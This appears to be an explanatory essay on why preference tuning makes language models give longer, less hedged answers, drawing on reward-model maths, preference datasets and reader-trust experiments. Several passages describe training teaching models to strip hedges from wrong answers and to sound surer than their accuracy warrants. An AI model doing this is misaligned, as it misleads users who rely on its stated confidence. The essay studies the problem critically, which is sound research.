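# Why preference-tuned language models can become both wordier and less hedged

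## The two findings and why they seem to conflict

Preference tuning is a late stage of training in which a language model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. By then the model can continue almost any text, and training on example replies has usually taught it to answer questions instead of just continuing them. The comparisons teach it what examples convey badly, such as how thorough an answer should be and how sure it should sound.

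Researchers have reported that, as side effects of preference tuning, models give longer answers and express less doubt. These findings seem to conflict because expressing doubt takes words, and training that favours longer answers ought to leave plenty of room for it.

### From paired answers to a trained model

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the classic recipe in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Then they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

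A comparison consists of a prompt, two answers to it (call them A and B), and a verdict on which is better. The verdict may come from a person or from a language-model judge, meaning a general language model with instructions to compare answers. The reward model takes a prompt with one answer and returns a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry formula, a standard statistical model of pairwise contests, links those numbers to the verdicts:

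P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has about an 88% chance. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons.

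The formula uses only the raters' verdicts, which record that A won but not whether it won for being correct, complete or pleasant to read. If longer answers win somewhat more often than chance, the reward model can fit the verdicts better by rewarding length, even if raters actually liked something else that tends to come with length. It can also penalize phrases such as "I think" if they appear more often in the losing answers.

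The language model being trained is called the policy. It generates answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model limits these changes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that drops the separate reward model. It uses the comparisons to make preferred answers more probable, and rejected ones less probable, relative to the starting model. The policy then contains an implicit reward, so a pattern in the verdicts can still shape its answers.

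### The findings in their plainest form

Preference tuning can make a model's answers longer. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons between answers. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word pieces) on open-ended questions, where people judged the answers; from 203 to 257 on technical questions, where upvotes served as the judgments; and from 59 to 94 on dialogues, where the preferences were machine-made. Those models are now old, but at least one recent comparison found a difference in the same direction. In *PRISM-X* (2026), preference-tuned models gave first replies 71 characters (roughly a dozen words) longer than models without that tuning, and the gap reached 297 characters over a whole conversation.

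Longer answers are not necessarily worse. Lambert attributes the growth in length to many users liking fuller answers, which can feel more thorough or trustworthy to someone judging quickly. Strictly speaking, length bias is only the part of the preference for longer answers that better quality doesn't explain.

The usual reference for the hedging finding is *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024). It sorts the phrases models use to signal how certain they are into weakeners, more commonly called hedges, which express doubt ("I'm not sure", "maybe"), and strengtheners, which express certainty ("I'm certain"). In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, models without preference tuning produced more hedges than strengtheners, while the preference-tuned versions did the reverse. This result concerns the balance between the two kinds of phrase, mostly under prompts that asked for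 some signal of certainty, so it doesn't show that tuned models stop hedging.

An invented question makes the two findings easier to hold side by side: how long do cooked lentils keep in the fridge?

| | Plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Cooked lentils keep for four days in the fridge. | I think cooked lentils keep for four days in the fridge. |
| Long | Cooked lentils keep for four days in the fridge. Let them cool first, then put them in a sealed container. They also freeze well and keep for three months that way. | I think cooked lentils keep for four days in the fridge, but I'm not sure. Let them cool first, then put them in a sealed container. They also freeze well and perhaps keep for three months that way. |

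According to the length finding, answers move from the top row to the bottom one, and according to the hedging finding, they move from the right-hand column to the left. If both findings hold for the same model on the same questions, its answers should gather in the bottom left corner, where answers are long and plain.

### Why that corner looks like the wrong place to end up

Hedging adds words to an answer. The short plain answer has nine words and the short hedged one has eleven; the long answers have 31 and 38. A reward model that scored only length would therefore score the hedged version higher in both rows. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the converse point that penalising length discourages hedging. By the same logic, rewarding length should encourage it.

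Wordiness and hedging also tend to appear together when someone rewrites a text to be longer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates wordiness with a short sentence about the benefits of exercise and a padded version of it. The short sentence states flatly that exercise improves cardiovascular health. The padded version was meant to change the length, but it also adds a hedge by saying that individuals "may experience" the improvement.

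Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, found that models tended to be more uncertain when they gave wordier answers, so one might expect the longest answers to contain the most hedging.

### Four things that go by the name of confidence

The two findings seem to conflict partly because "confident" has no fixed meaning in this literature, which uses at least four different measurements. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) observes that evaluations have generally examined hedging, stated confidence and refusal to answer separately. *BiasReducer* (2026), which describes a method for correcting reward models, lists hedging as one bias and evaluates on a benchmark with separate subsets for assertiveness and concreteness.

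The most common sign of confidence in an answer is the absence of hedges. An answer with neither a hedge nor a strengthener is a plain statement. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, readers relied on plain statements about as readily as on answers that opened with a strengthener. So removing a hedge makes an answer sound surer even if nothing replaces it.

Using strengtheners is different from omitting hedges, and it is much rarer in the answers people see. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put factual questions to five current open-weight models without asking them to signal certainty. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge, but only 2.1% contained assertive wording such as "definitely". These models would therefore look modest if judged by their strengtheners but rash if judged by their hedges. The 75.3% could be lower if "likely" counted as a hedge, because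 the study put words like "likely" and "generally" in a middle category with plain statements. The study also has no untuned models for comparison, so it shows that unhedged errors are common but not that preference tuning made them so.

A model can also state a confidence level, as a number or a word, usually because the prompt asks for one. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) had models rate their answers from 0 to 10. The preference-tuned versions gave ratings clustered near the top of the scale, while the versions before tuning spread their ratings more widely. Ordinary users rarely ask for such a number, and it does not necessarily change with the wording of the answer around it.

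The last measurement concerns how specific the content is. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) point out in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* that a speaker in doubt can say something less precise instead of hedging. For example, "in the 1880s" is more likely to be correct than "in 1884", so it doesn't need an "I think". Bharadwaj and colleagues study a related habit they call vagueness, which is making many unspecific claims in place of a few specific ones. Their example answer, that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being", contains no expression of doubt and almost no definite claims.

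Raters may well discourage this kind of retreat. According to *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), human and model raters are often instructed to favour the more specific answer. *PRISM-X* did find that tuned models scored about half a point higher on specificity, on a ten-point scale.

Variants of the lentil answer show how far apart the four can drift.

| Answer | Hedge | Strengthener | Stated level | Content |
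|---|---|---|---|---|
| I think cooked lentils keep for four days in the fridge. | yes | no | none | specific |
| Cooked lentils keep for a good while in the fridge. | no | no | none | vague |
| I'm certain cooked lentils keep for a good while in the fridge. | no | yes | none | vague |
| Cooked lentils keep for four days in the fridge. Confidence: 3 out of 10. | no | no | low | specific |

The second answer counts as confident when judged by its hedges, but as evasive when judged by its content. The fourth reads as a plain statement until its last five words. Counting its hedges and recording its stated confidence level would give different results, though both would be accurate.

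None of the four shows whether an answer is correct. Calibration compares the confidence a model expresses with how often it is right. Among the answers that Sadi and colleagues collected, 64.0% of those with a hedge were wrong, compared with 40.2% of those without one. Hedges therefore carried some information about error, though not enough to separate good answers from bad ones. A model that stops hedging deprives readers of that information, so the second finding matters for more than style.

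### Candidate explanations

Five explanations could reconcile the two findings or dissolve the conflict between them. They do not exclude one another.

- The extra words may simply not be hedges. A reward that gives points for length and takes points away for doubt has no contradiction in it, provided the policy can find other things to add, such as storage advice for lentils. Whether the sums come out that way depends on how large the two effects are.

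- Hedges may become sparser without becoming fewer. The short hedged answer about lentils has one hedge in eleven words, or about nine per hundred. The long hedged answer has three in 38, or about eight per hundred. Its hedge density is lower although it expresses doubt three times as often. A study that counts per word and a study that counts per answer would report opposite trends from the same pair.

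- The two pressures may come from different raters. People might favour length while reward models or language-model judges punish hedges, or the reverse. Bharadwaj and colleagues put the same pairs of answers to people and to models, and the models went against the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Those pairs varied length and vagueness, among other features, but not hedging as such.

- The findings may belong to different generations of reward model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for both biases. An older one favoured wordy answers, while several newer ones penalised them. All five preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong answer. On that evidence the preference for length has weakened or reversed in some newer reward models and the dislike of hedges has not. The older model had both biases at once, though, so a difference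 between generations cannot be the whole story.

- One of the findings may be weaker than its reputation. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a recent reward model with no penalty on length, its stated confidence stayed where it had started. That counts against the idea that preference tuning always inflates confidence. But the starting point was an instruction-following model that Meta had already preference-tuned, so an earlier rise could be sitting in the baseline, and a stated level says little about how many hedges the answers contained.

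## How one reward can favour length and penalise hedges

An invented reward that pays for length and charges for doubt shows how the sums can work out:

r = 0.5 × (length in hundreds of tokens) − 0.8 × (number of hedges)

Every hundred tokens earns half a point and every hedge costs 0.8 points. No real reward model is this simple.

| Answer | Points from length | Points from hedges | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
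| 100 tokens, plain | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 110 tokens, two hedges | 0.55 | −1.60 | −1.05 |
| 300 tokens, two hedges | 1.50 | −1.60 | −0.10 |
| 300 tokens, plain | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the long plain answer would beat the short plain one about 73% of the time. The long hedged answer would beat the short plain one only about 35% of the time, despite being three times as long.

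Hedges add very little length. The two hedges in the second answer add ten tokens, which raise the score by 0.05 points, while the penalty for hedging lowers it by 1.60. The reward for length would have to be 32 times as large for the tokens in a five-token hedge to offset its penalty.

### Partial and raw effects

The numbers 0.5 and −0.8 are partial effects, which means each gives the change in score when one feature changes and the other stays fixed. A researcher who has only answers and their scores may instead measure the raw effect, which is how the score changes with one feature while everything that usually accompanies it changes too.

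Suppose that longer answers in the pile tend to contain more hedges, at a rate of 0.25 per extra hundred tokens. The raw effect of length is then

0.5 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.3

so length looks less valuable than it is. Suppose also that each extra hedge comes with 200 more tokens on average. The raw effect of a hedge is

−0.8 + 0.5 × 2 = +0.2

and hedges look as if they raise the score, although the reward penalises every one of them.

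Both rates can hold in the same data because length does not exactly determine the number of hedges. If it did, 0.25 hedges per hundred tokens would imply 400 tokens per hedge. With a correlation of about 0.71 between length and hedge count, both averages come out as stated. One researcher could then report that the reward model favours hedges and another that it penalises them, from the same data, because only the second held length fixed.

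Whether a reward appears to favour or penalise length and hedges depends on the sample of answers as well as on the reward itself. Hedges look favoured when each one comes with more than 160 extra tokens. Length looks penalised when hedges rise by more than 0.625 per hundred tokens, which could happen if a model writes longer, more hedged answers when it is unsure. Two studies of the same reward model can therefore find opposite effects just because they collected answers from different language models.

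This problem affects real measurements. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated it by adding typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter of a review should not affect its reward, but a simple comparison of average scores showed a penalty for starting with a vowel, which grew as they added more typos.

One remedy is to have a language model rewrite each answer so that only the feature of interest changes. But the model also fixed typos, so comparing originals with rewrites was still misleading. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrote each text twice, changing the feature and then changing it back, and compared the two rewrites. Both had their typos fixed, so the effect of those fixes cancelled out and the estimated effect of the vowel stayed near zero.

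When they applied the method to leading 2024 reward models, length had a much smaller effect than in the plain comparison. They suggested that reported length bias might be mainly an artefact of such plain comparisons.

That conclusion depends on the rewriter making the same stray changes in both directions. Typo repairs meet this condition, but changes in hedging might not. If a rewriter adds 100 tokens and one "may" when it lengthens an answer, and removes both when it shortens the answer, the effect of the "may" does not cancel out. Under the invented reward, the measured effect of the 100 tokens would be 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the reward would appear to penalise length even though it favours it.

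### What training does with the scores

Training turns differences in score into differences in how often the policy gives each answer. In the regularised form, it maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second penalises the policy π for moving away from the starting model π_ref. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

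At the best trade-off, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another gains nothing. This requires r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) to be the same for every answer to a given prompt. Rearranging gives the optimum, which Lamparth and colleagues take as the starting point for their formal account of what happens when developers edit a reward:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by the exponential of its score divided by β, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. Actual training only approximates this.

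At β = 1, the odds of the long plain answer against the short plain one rise by a factor of e^1.0, or about 2.7. Its odds against the long hedged answer rise by a factor of e^1.6, or about 5.0. The odds of the long hedged answer against the short plain one fall to e^−0.6, or about 0.55, times their previous value.

How often the tuned model gives each answer depends on the starting model. The table gives two invented starting models. One produces the four answers equally often. The other resembles a model that writes longer answers when uncertain, so its long answers are nearly always hedged and its short ones nearly always plain.

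| | Even start | After training, β = 1 | Rambling start | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens, plain | 25% | 22% | 45% | 53% | 14% |
| 110 tokens, two hedges | 25% | 5% | 5% | 1% | under 1% |
| 300 tokens, two hedges | 25% | 12% | 45% | 29% | 1% |
| 300 tokens, plain | 25% | 61% | 5% | 16% | 85% |
| Average length in tokens | 203 | 246 | 201 | 191 | 272 |
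| Average number of hedges | 1.00 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.03 |

From the even start, answers get longer and lose about two thirds of their hedges, so one reward produces both findings.

The rambling start is less tidy. At β = 1 its answers get slightly *shorter*, under a reward that pays for length. Most of its long answers carry hedges, so cutting hedged answers also cuts long ones, and long plain answers are too rare at first to make up the difference. Only with a much weaker penalty for drifting, at β = 0.25, does the long plain answer take over. (Multiplying all the scores by four would do the same as dividing β by four, so a reward model's scale matters as well as its ranking of the answers.)

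Lamparth and colleagues show that when the reward is linear and the starting model's features follow a bell-shaped distribution, training moves the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. For length, this equals the variance of length times the raw effect of length, divided by β. In the rambling start, hedges rise by about 0.81 for each extra hundred tokens. This is above 0.625, the point at which the raw effect of length turns negative, and length falls at β = 1, as expected.

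A raw effect can describe the reward model poorly and still predict the results of light training well, provided the researcher measures it on the starting model's own answers to the same prompt. A reward that favours length and penalises hedges may not make the model both wordier and less hedged, because the starting model also has to give long, unhedged answers often enough for training to reinforce them.

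### Hedges per answer and hedges per word

As with the lentil answers, a longer text can contain more hedges at a lower density, so its score depends on whether the reward penalises the number of hedges or their density. For example, a 400-token answer with four hedges has 1.0 per hundred tokens, while a 110-token answer with two has about 1.8.

The invented reward penalises the number of hedges, so it gives the longer answer −1.20, slightly worse than the shorter one's −1.05. If it instead subtracted 0.8 points for each hedge *per hundred tokens*, the shorter answer would score −0.90 and the longer one +1.20. A policy could then reduce the penalty by adding text around its hedges without removing any, because hedge density would fall as the answer grew longer.

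The choice of unit also changes what a regression reports about length. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) relates reward to several features of the text, including response length and the number of cautious phrases per hundred words. These phrases had the largest coefficient of any linguistic feature in two of its training environments. (The list is broad: it includes "may be" but also "such as" and "lead to".)

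Holding density fixed is not the same as holding the count fixed, because a longer answer of equal density contains more hedges. If d is the number of hedges per hundred tokens, the invented reward becomes

r = (0.5 − 0.8 × d) × (length in hundreds of tokens)

At one hedge per 200 tokens, each extra hundred tokens raises the reward by only 0.1 points, and at one hedge per hundred tokens it lowers the reward by 0.3. A study that controls for hedge density could therefore find no length bias, or a negative one, even though the reward adds half a point per hundred tokens before the hedge penalty.

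Puri and Prakash (2026) report real counts in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*. They studied whether reward models trained to prefer harmful advice in one field come to prefer it in others, and they checked their pairs of answers for differences in length and hedging. As a control, they trained on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers in which the politer answer was labelled "chosen". The densities in the last column are calculated from their averages.

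| Set of pairs | Answer | Tokens | Hedge words | Hedge words per hundred tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness control | chosen (politer) | 138.5 | 6.05 | 4.4 |
| Politeness control | rejected | 107.2 | 4.43 | 4.1 |
| Medical training | chosen (harmful) | 221.4 | 5.76 | 2.6 |
| Medical training | rejected (sound) | 235.1 | 5.85 | 2.5 |
| Evaluation | chosen (harmful) | 174.3 | 3.40 | 2.0 |
| Evaluation | rejected (sound) | 178.9 | 2.63 | 1.5 |

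The relationship between length and hedging varies even within one project. In the control pairs, the chosen answers are 29% longer and contain 37% more hedges, so hedge density, the number of hedges relative to length, barely changes. In the medical training pairs, the chosen answers have very slightly fewer hedges but a very slightly higher density. In the evaluation pairs, the chosen answers are a little shorter and have both more hedges and a higher density.

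The researchers assigned the control pairs' labels by politeness, so the pairs can't show whether people like hedges. They do show what a reward model could learn from such labels. The original reward model preferred the politer answer in only 40% of the pairs. After the model was trained on the control pairs, the rank correlation between its preferences on the evaluation pairs and the difference in hedges rose from 0.07 to 0.26.

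That is a raw correlation. The politer answers tended to be less specific as well as more hedged, and 41% of them had an exclamation mark where the other answer had none. The rise is consistent with a model that learned to favour hedges, but the other differences could also have produced it.

The same pairs also show that extra length does not always offset a hedge penalty. Each additional hedge in the chosen answers came with only about 19 more tokens, far short of the 160 needed to offset it under the invented reward, which would therefore prefer the rejected answers by about 1.1 points. A penalty of 0.8 per hedge may be far too harsh when the counted words are this frequent, but it would have to fall below about 0.1 for the extra length to offset the extra hedges.

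### What the linear reward leaves out

The invented reward subtracts the same amount for every hedge, whatever the answer's length. A real reward model might penalise a hedge less in a long answer, where it qualifies one claim among many, than in a one-sentence reply. Adding an interaction term of +0.2 × (length in hundreds of tokens) × (number of hedges) would reduce the penalty per hedge to 0.58 points at 110 tokens and 0.2 points at 300. The long hedged answer would then score 1.1, more than the short plain one, reversing one of the results above. The long plain answer would still score highest.

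A hedge's effect on the score could also depend on whether the claim is correct, since doubt about a wrong claim is more useful than doubt about a right one. Such interactions are also a problem for the double-rewriting method, because the proof that it works assumes that unintended changes add to the score independently of the feature under study.

Extra length probably doesn't keep raising the reward at the same rate. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases sloped slightly downwards. They used dialogue data and plotted answers of up to about 300 tokens, so the curve may flatten at a different length for other kinds of answer. It also doesn't control for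 other things that change as answers get longer, which could explain some of the flattening.

If the reward for length flattens out, it still favours longer answers, but less strongly, while the penalty on hedges stays the same. Suppose the invented reward gave 0.5 points for the first hundred tokens and 0.1 for each hundred after that. The long plain answer would score 0.7 instead of 1.5, and its chance of beating the short plain one would drop from 73% to 55%. Past the first hundred tokens, an answer would need 800 more tokens to make up for one hedge.

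The right length also depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues note that users sometimes ask for a longer or more detailed answer, and rewarding length then partly rewards doing as asked. A question can also raise or lower the scores of all its answers, whatever their length. These shifts cancel out of the training optimum, but they still affect a correlation between length and reward computed over many prompts.

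Reward can correlate much more strongly with length across prompts than among answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues had a small Llama model write 64 answers to each of several hundred prompts and scored them with five reward models. With all the prompts pooled, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.316 in absolute value. Among answers to the same prompt, it averaged 0.103, and for one reward model it was slightly negative. Much of the apparent preference for longer answers therefore came from differences between prompts, which do not reward a policy for writing more.

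## What human raters choose: preference records and reader experiments

The reward in the worked example favored length and penalized hedges from the start. A real reward model most likely learns such tendencies from the human choices it trains on. Researchers have looked for both tendencies in records of those choices. They have also run experiments that vary how sure an answer sounds and observe how readers use it.

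### Hedges in the records

Zhou and colleagues searched four datasets of comparisons for hedges and strengtheners: OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness (HH-RLHF), and Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise. The OpenAssistant project had used all four to train an openly available reward model. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two, because every pair has one chosen and one rejected text.

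| | Share of chosen texts with one | Share of rejected texts with one | How often a text with one won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | 47.1% |
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% | 48.0% |

Raters in Zhou and colleagues' study disliked hedges but did not like added certainty either. Strengtheners were slightly rarer in the chosen texts, though the researchers had expected raters to like them. In head-to-head comparisons, raters chose plain text 9% more often than strengthened text. They chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than strengthened text.

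A reward model trained on such choices would teach a policy to drop "I think", but not to replace it with "I'm certain". The OpenAssistant reward model ranked plain statements first and hedges last. The pattern also fits the answers that Sadi and colleagues collected, in which strengtheners were rare.

The differences are small, though. About 45 in a thousand chosen texts contain a hedge, compared with about 50 in a thousand rejected ones. By these counts, at most 9.5% of pairs have a hedge in either text, and the rest give no information about whether raters prefer hedging. The true share with hedges could be higher, because Zhou and colleagues took their lists of phrases from models' answers to multiple-choice questions, and dialogues may contain other expressions of doubt. One of the four datasets also appears from its name to be synthetic, so some of the preferences may not come from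 humans.

The head-to-head figures are less consistent than the ranking suggests. If 9% means nine percentage points, plain text beats strengthened text by 54.5 to 45.5, and strengthened text beats hedged text by 54 to 46. If each kind of text had one fixed Bradley–Terry score, plain text should then beat hedged text by about 17 points, but the reported gap is nine. Each comparison uses a different set of pairs, with different prompts and content, so raters were probably responding to more than the phrases.

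### How often the longer answer wins

Longer answers have a clearer advantage. Findeis and colleagues (2025) had a language model apply the rule "prefer the longer answer" to two sets of human votes. The rule matched 57.1% of the votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. It matched 57.7% of those in PRISM, a collection of conversations, many about contentious topics such as abortion and religion.

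The rule picked a response in more than 96% of the pairs. Almost every comparison therefore gives a reward model some information about length, but few give it any about hedges. That alone could make length easier to learn.

A length rule that is right 57% of the time is still wrong in about three pairs out of seven, so these raters did not choose by length alone. But Lamparth and colleagues cite Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) for the finding that preference tuning greatly amplified a small length skew already present in the data. The same could happen with hedges, so Zhou and colleagues' counts may matter even though the gaps are small.

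### What raters reject when they reject uncertainty

A model can express uncertainty by saying that it has no idea, or by giving a full recommendation and adding that the choice depends on the user's budget. Counting phrases can't separate these cases well, and a newer analysis suggests that raters treat them differently.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for features that predict raters' choices without choosing the features in advance. They turned each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, and subtracted one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks such differences into a few recurring parts, then produced 32 candidate features for each dataset, about four of which were active in a typical pair.

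A language model described each feature after seeing five pairs in which that feature was strong. A second model used the description to label 300 new pairs, and the researchers kept the feature only if those labels agreed well enough with the autoencoder. They then estimated how each feature related to raters' choices while holding the difference in word count fixed.

The table gives the features most directly related to doubt and directness. Each figure is an answer's predicted chance of winning when it has the feature, minus its chance when its rival has the feature instead. A figure of −14 means that an answer with the feature wins about 43% of the time and its rival about 57%.

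| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| PRISM | expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| PRISM | asserts definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 |
| LMArena (the new name of Chatbot Arena) | frames things cautiously, with disclaimers, hypotheticals or views attributed to others | −21 |
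| Reddit comments | gives a definitive answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | makes the answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances | +1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | gives a definitive answer instead of hedging or refusing | +9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | uses tentative language instead of direct statements | +3 |

Raters most clearly penalize answers that express uncertainty instead of answering. They respond less consistently to answers that are only qualified by doubt, sometimes favoring them and sometimes penalizing them. In PRISM, where people often asked about religion or politics, raters disliked definitive opinions, but they also disliked a refusal to express any view on a controversial topic (−14 points). They seem to have wanted the model to engage with the question and stay balanced.

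In the Community Alignment dataset, raters chose among four answers that one model had written to reflect diverse values. One rater chose an answer that said a B1 or B2 level in a language would do for most jobs but that senior or research roles might call for C1. The rater liked the distinction between careers and complained that another answer was "being too strict". On average, though, qualifying a claim in this way made almost no difference to raters' choices.

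The two PKU-SafeRLHF rows look contradictory. One description groups hedging with refusing, and raters prefer the definitive answer. The other is about tentative wording, and raters slightly prefer the tentative answer. Three points is too little to draw a conclusion from, and this dataset concerns safety, so raters may have chosen a tentative answer because it avoided helping with something harmful. Still, the two results show how much a measured "dislike of hedging" depends on what else the researchers count as hedging.

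The LMArena data doesn't fit well with the idea that raters dislike only non-answers. Disclaimers and hypotheticals can accompany a good answer, yet in LMArena they came with a 21-point penalty, the largest in the table. But many refusals also include disclaimers, and refusing had the strongest effect of any feature in that dataset, a 31-point penalty. Movva and colleagues estimated each feature's effect with length held fixed but not the other features, so the 21 points may include some of the dislike of refusals.

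These estimates also provide little evidence about doubt over facts. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, as far as they could identify them. The remaining questions were mostly advice, opinion and conversation, where a rater can seldom tell whether a hedge was warranted. On LMArena, the features captured 93% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance, but on HH-RLHF they captured only 30%, so they leave out most of what drove the choices in HH-RLHF.

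A reward model can overgeneralise from the choices in HH-RLHF. Movva and colleagues warn that a model may learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty, when it should learn to give a helpful answer where it can.

### The same votes can favour length and penalise caution

In both the LMArena and PRISM votes, people tended to favour longer answers and to penalise hedges, at least those expressing broad kinds of doubt. The two pressures therefore need not come from different raters, with people favouring length and models penalising hedges.

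To estimate roughly how the length rule's success rate and the penalties from Movva and colleagues might combine, we can convert both into differences in Bradley–Terry score, then add or subtract them.

| Comparison | LMArena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer against shorter answer | 57% | 58% |
| Cautious or uncertain answer against direct one, same length | 39.5% | 45% |
| Longer direct answer against shorter cautious one | 67% | 63% |
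| Longer cautious answer against shorter direct one | 46% | 53% |

In both sets the longer, direct answer does best, which is the combination in the lentil table that both findings favor. In the last row, the longer, cautious answer does slightly worse than the shorter, direct one on LMArena and slightly better in PRISM.

These figures are illustrative. They assume that the two effects add up, and they combine estimates from different samples of the votes. The length rule also treats a one-word difference the same as a 300-word difference, and it doesn't adjust for other differences between the answers. On LMArena, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's win rate by 19 points even at equal length, so part of the apparent preference for longer answers may be a preference for this formatting.

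Human raters also penalize hedges much less than the invented reward does. Under that reward, a long answer with two hedges beat a short plain one only about 35% of the time. If real reward models turn out to penalize hedges heavily, raters' average dislike of hedges may not fully explain it.

### Why hedged answers could lose even if nobody minded hedges

Correctness is the most obvious confounder in the preference records. In Sadi and colleagues' data, 36.0% of hedged answers were correct, compared with 59.8% of unhedged ones.

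Imagine a rater who cares only about correctness, picks the right answer when just one is right, and otherwise tosses a coin. The hedged answer's chance of winning is

0.5 + (0.360 − 0.598) / 2 = 0.381

so it wins about 38% of the time, although the rater pays no attention to wording. That is a gap of 24 points, far more than the nine that Zhou and colleagues found between hedged and plain text.

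The calculation overstates the problem because the raters in the records compared two answers to the same question. Much of the difference in accuracy probably comes from hard questions, which lead to more hedges and more errors in every answer, so the gap between answers to the same question should be narrower. Correctness could still plausibly explain a nine-point difference, and the counts of hedges in chosen and rejected texts don't rule that out.

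Relevance can also make preference records misleading. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed environmental sustainability had a penalty of 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability tended to come up where nobody had asked about it, for example in reply to someone who wanted outfit ideas for a formal event. A general dislike of environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters described themselves as politically left or centre. Raters may likewise dislike a disclaimer because it appears where it isn't needed.

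Wording can also affect votes by making raters less likely to notice mistakes. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) found in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* that raters were less likely to detect factual errors in more assertive answers. This held both when the researchers varied the assertiveness themselves and when they only measured it. The result from varying it matters more here, because an association in existing answers could again reflect differences in content.

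Raters could mark hedged answers down more often without disliking hedges, simply because they miss more errors in unhedged answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of both hedged and unhedged answers contain an error, and that raters catch 50% of the errors in hedged answers but only 30% of those in unhedged ones. They would then mark down 20% of the hedged answers and 12% of the unhedged ones. Telling raters not to penalise hedges would not remove this bias, because they are marking answers down for errors. They would have to get better at finding errors in answers that sound sure.

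A reward model can learn to penalize hedging whichever of these causes is at work, so the distinction between them may not matter much at first. Training can then remove hedges from wrong answers, which is easier than correcting the answers.

### What readers do with a hedge

Experiments can settle some questions that preference records leave open, because the researcher controls how the answers differ. Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people in the United States to play a trivia game with an imaginary AI agent called Marvin. The questions were about the capitals of countries, and the researchers picked the hardest ones from a quiz site so that players could rely little on their own knowledge.

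Each player saw 106 questions, each with only the opening of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's...". They then chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. The reply stopped before giving an answer, so its content could not affect their choice.

Players relied on Marvin 89.4% of the time when the reply had a strengthener, 86.3% when it had neither a strengthener nor a hedge, and 9.5% when it had a hedge.

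Results for individual hedges vary widely around the average. Because 25 people judged each phrase, one person's judgment changes that phrase's result by four percentage points.

| Opening of the reply | Players who relied on it |
|---|---|
| I'm not completely sure, maybe it's | 0% |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I believe it's | 64% |
| It is likely it's | 68% |
| I'm pretty certain it's | 80% |
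| I'm sure it's | 88% |

Readers almost stopped relying on answers that admitted ignorance and added "maybe", but a milder phrase such as "I believe" left most of their reliance intact. The preference records show a similar difference between expressing doubt instead of answering and qualifying an answer. A study's choice of hedges can therefore largely determine how heavily hedging appears to be penalized. The invented reward deducted 0.8 points for every hedge, but if votes follow reliance at all, "I'm not sure" should be penalized far more than "I believe".

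In a second set of experiments, players saw Marvin's full answers over 50 rounds and learned after each round whether they had decided well. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking the answer up. Each version had 25 new players, and the researchers dropped the worst-performing fifth to screen out people who weren't trying.

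When Marvin hedged its wrong answers and strengthened its right ones, players made the right decision 97% of the time. After about 20 rounds they relied on nearly every strengthened answer and almost never on a hedged one, so they could clearly make good use of informative hedges.

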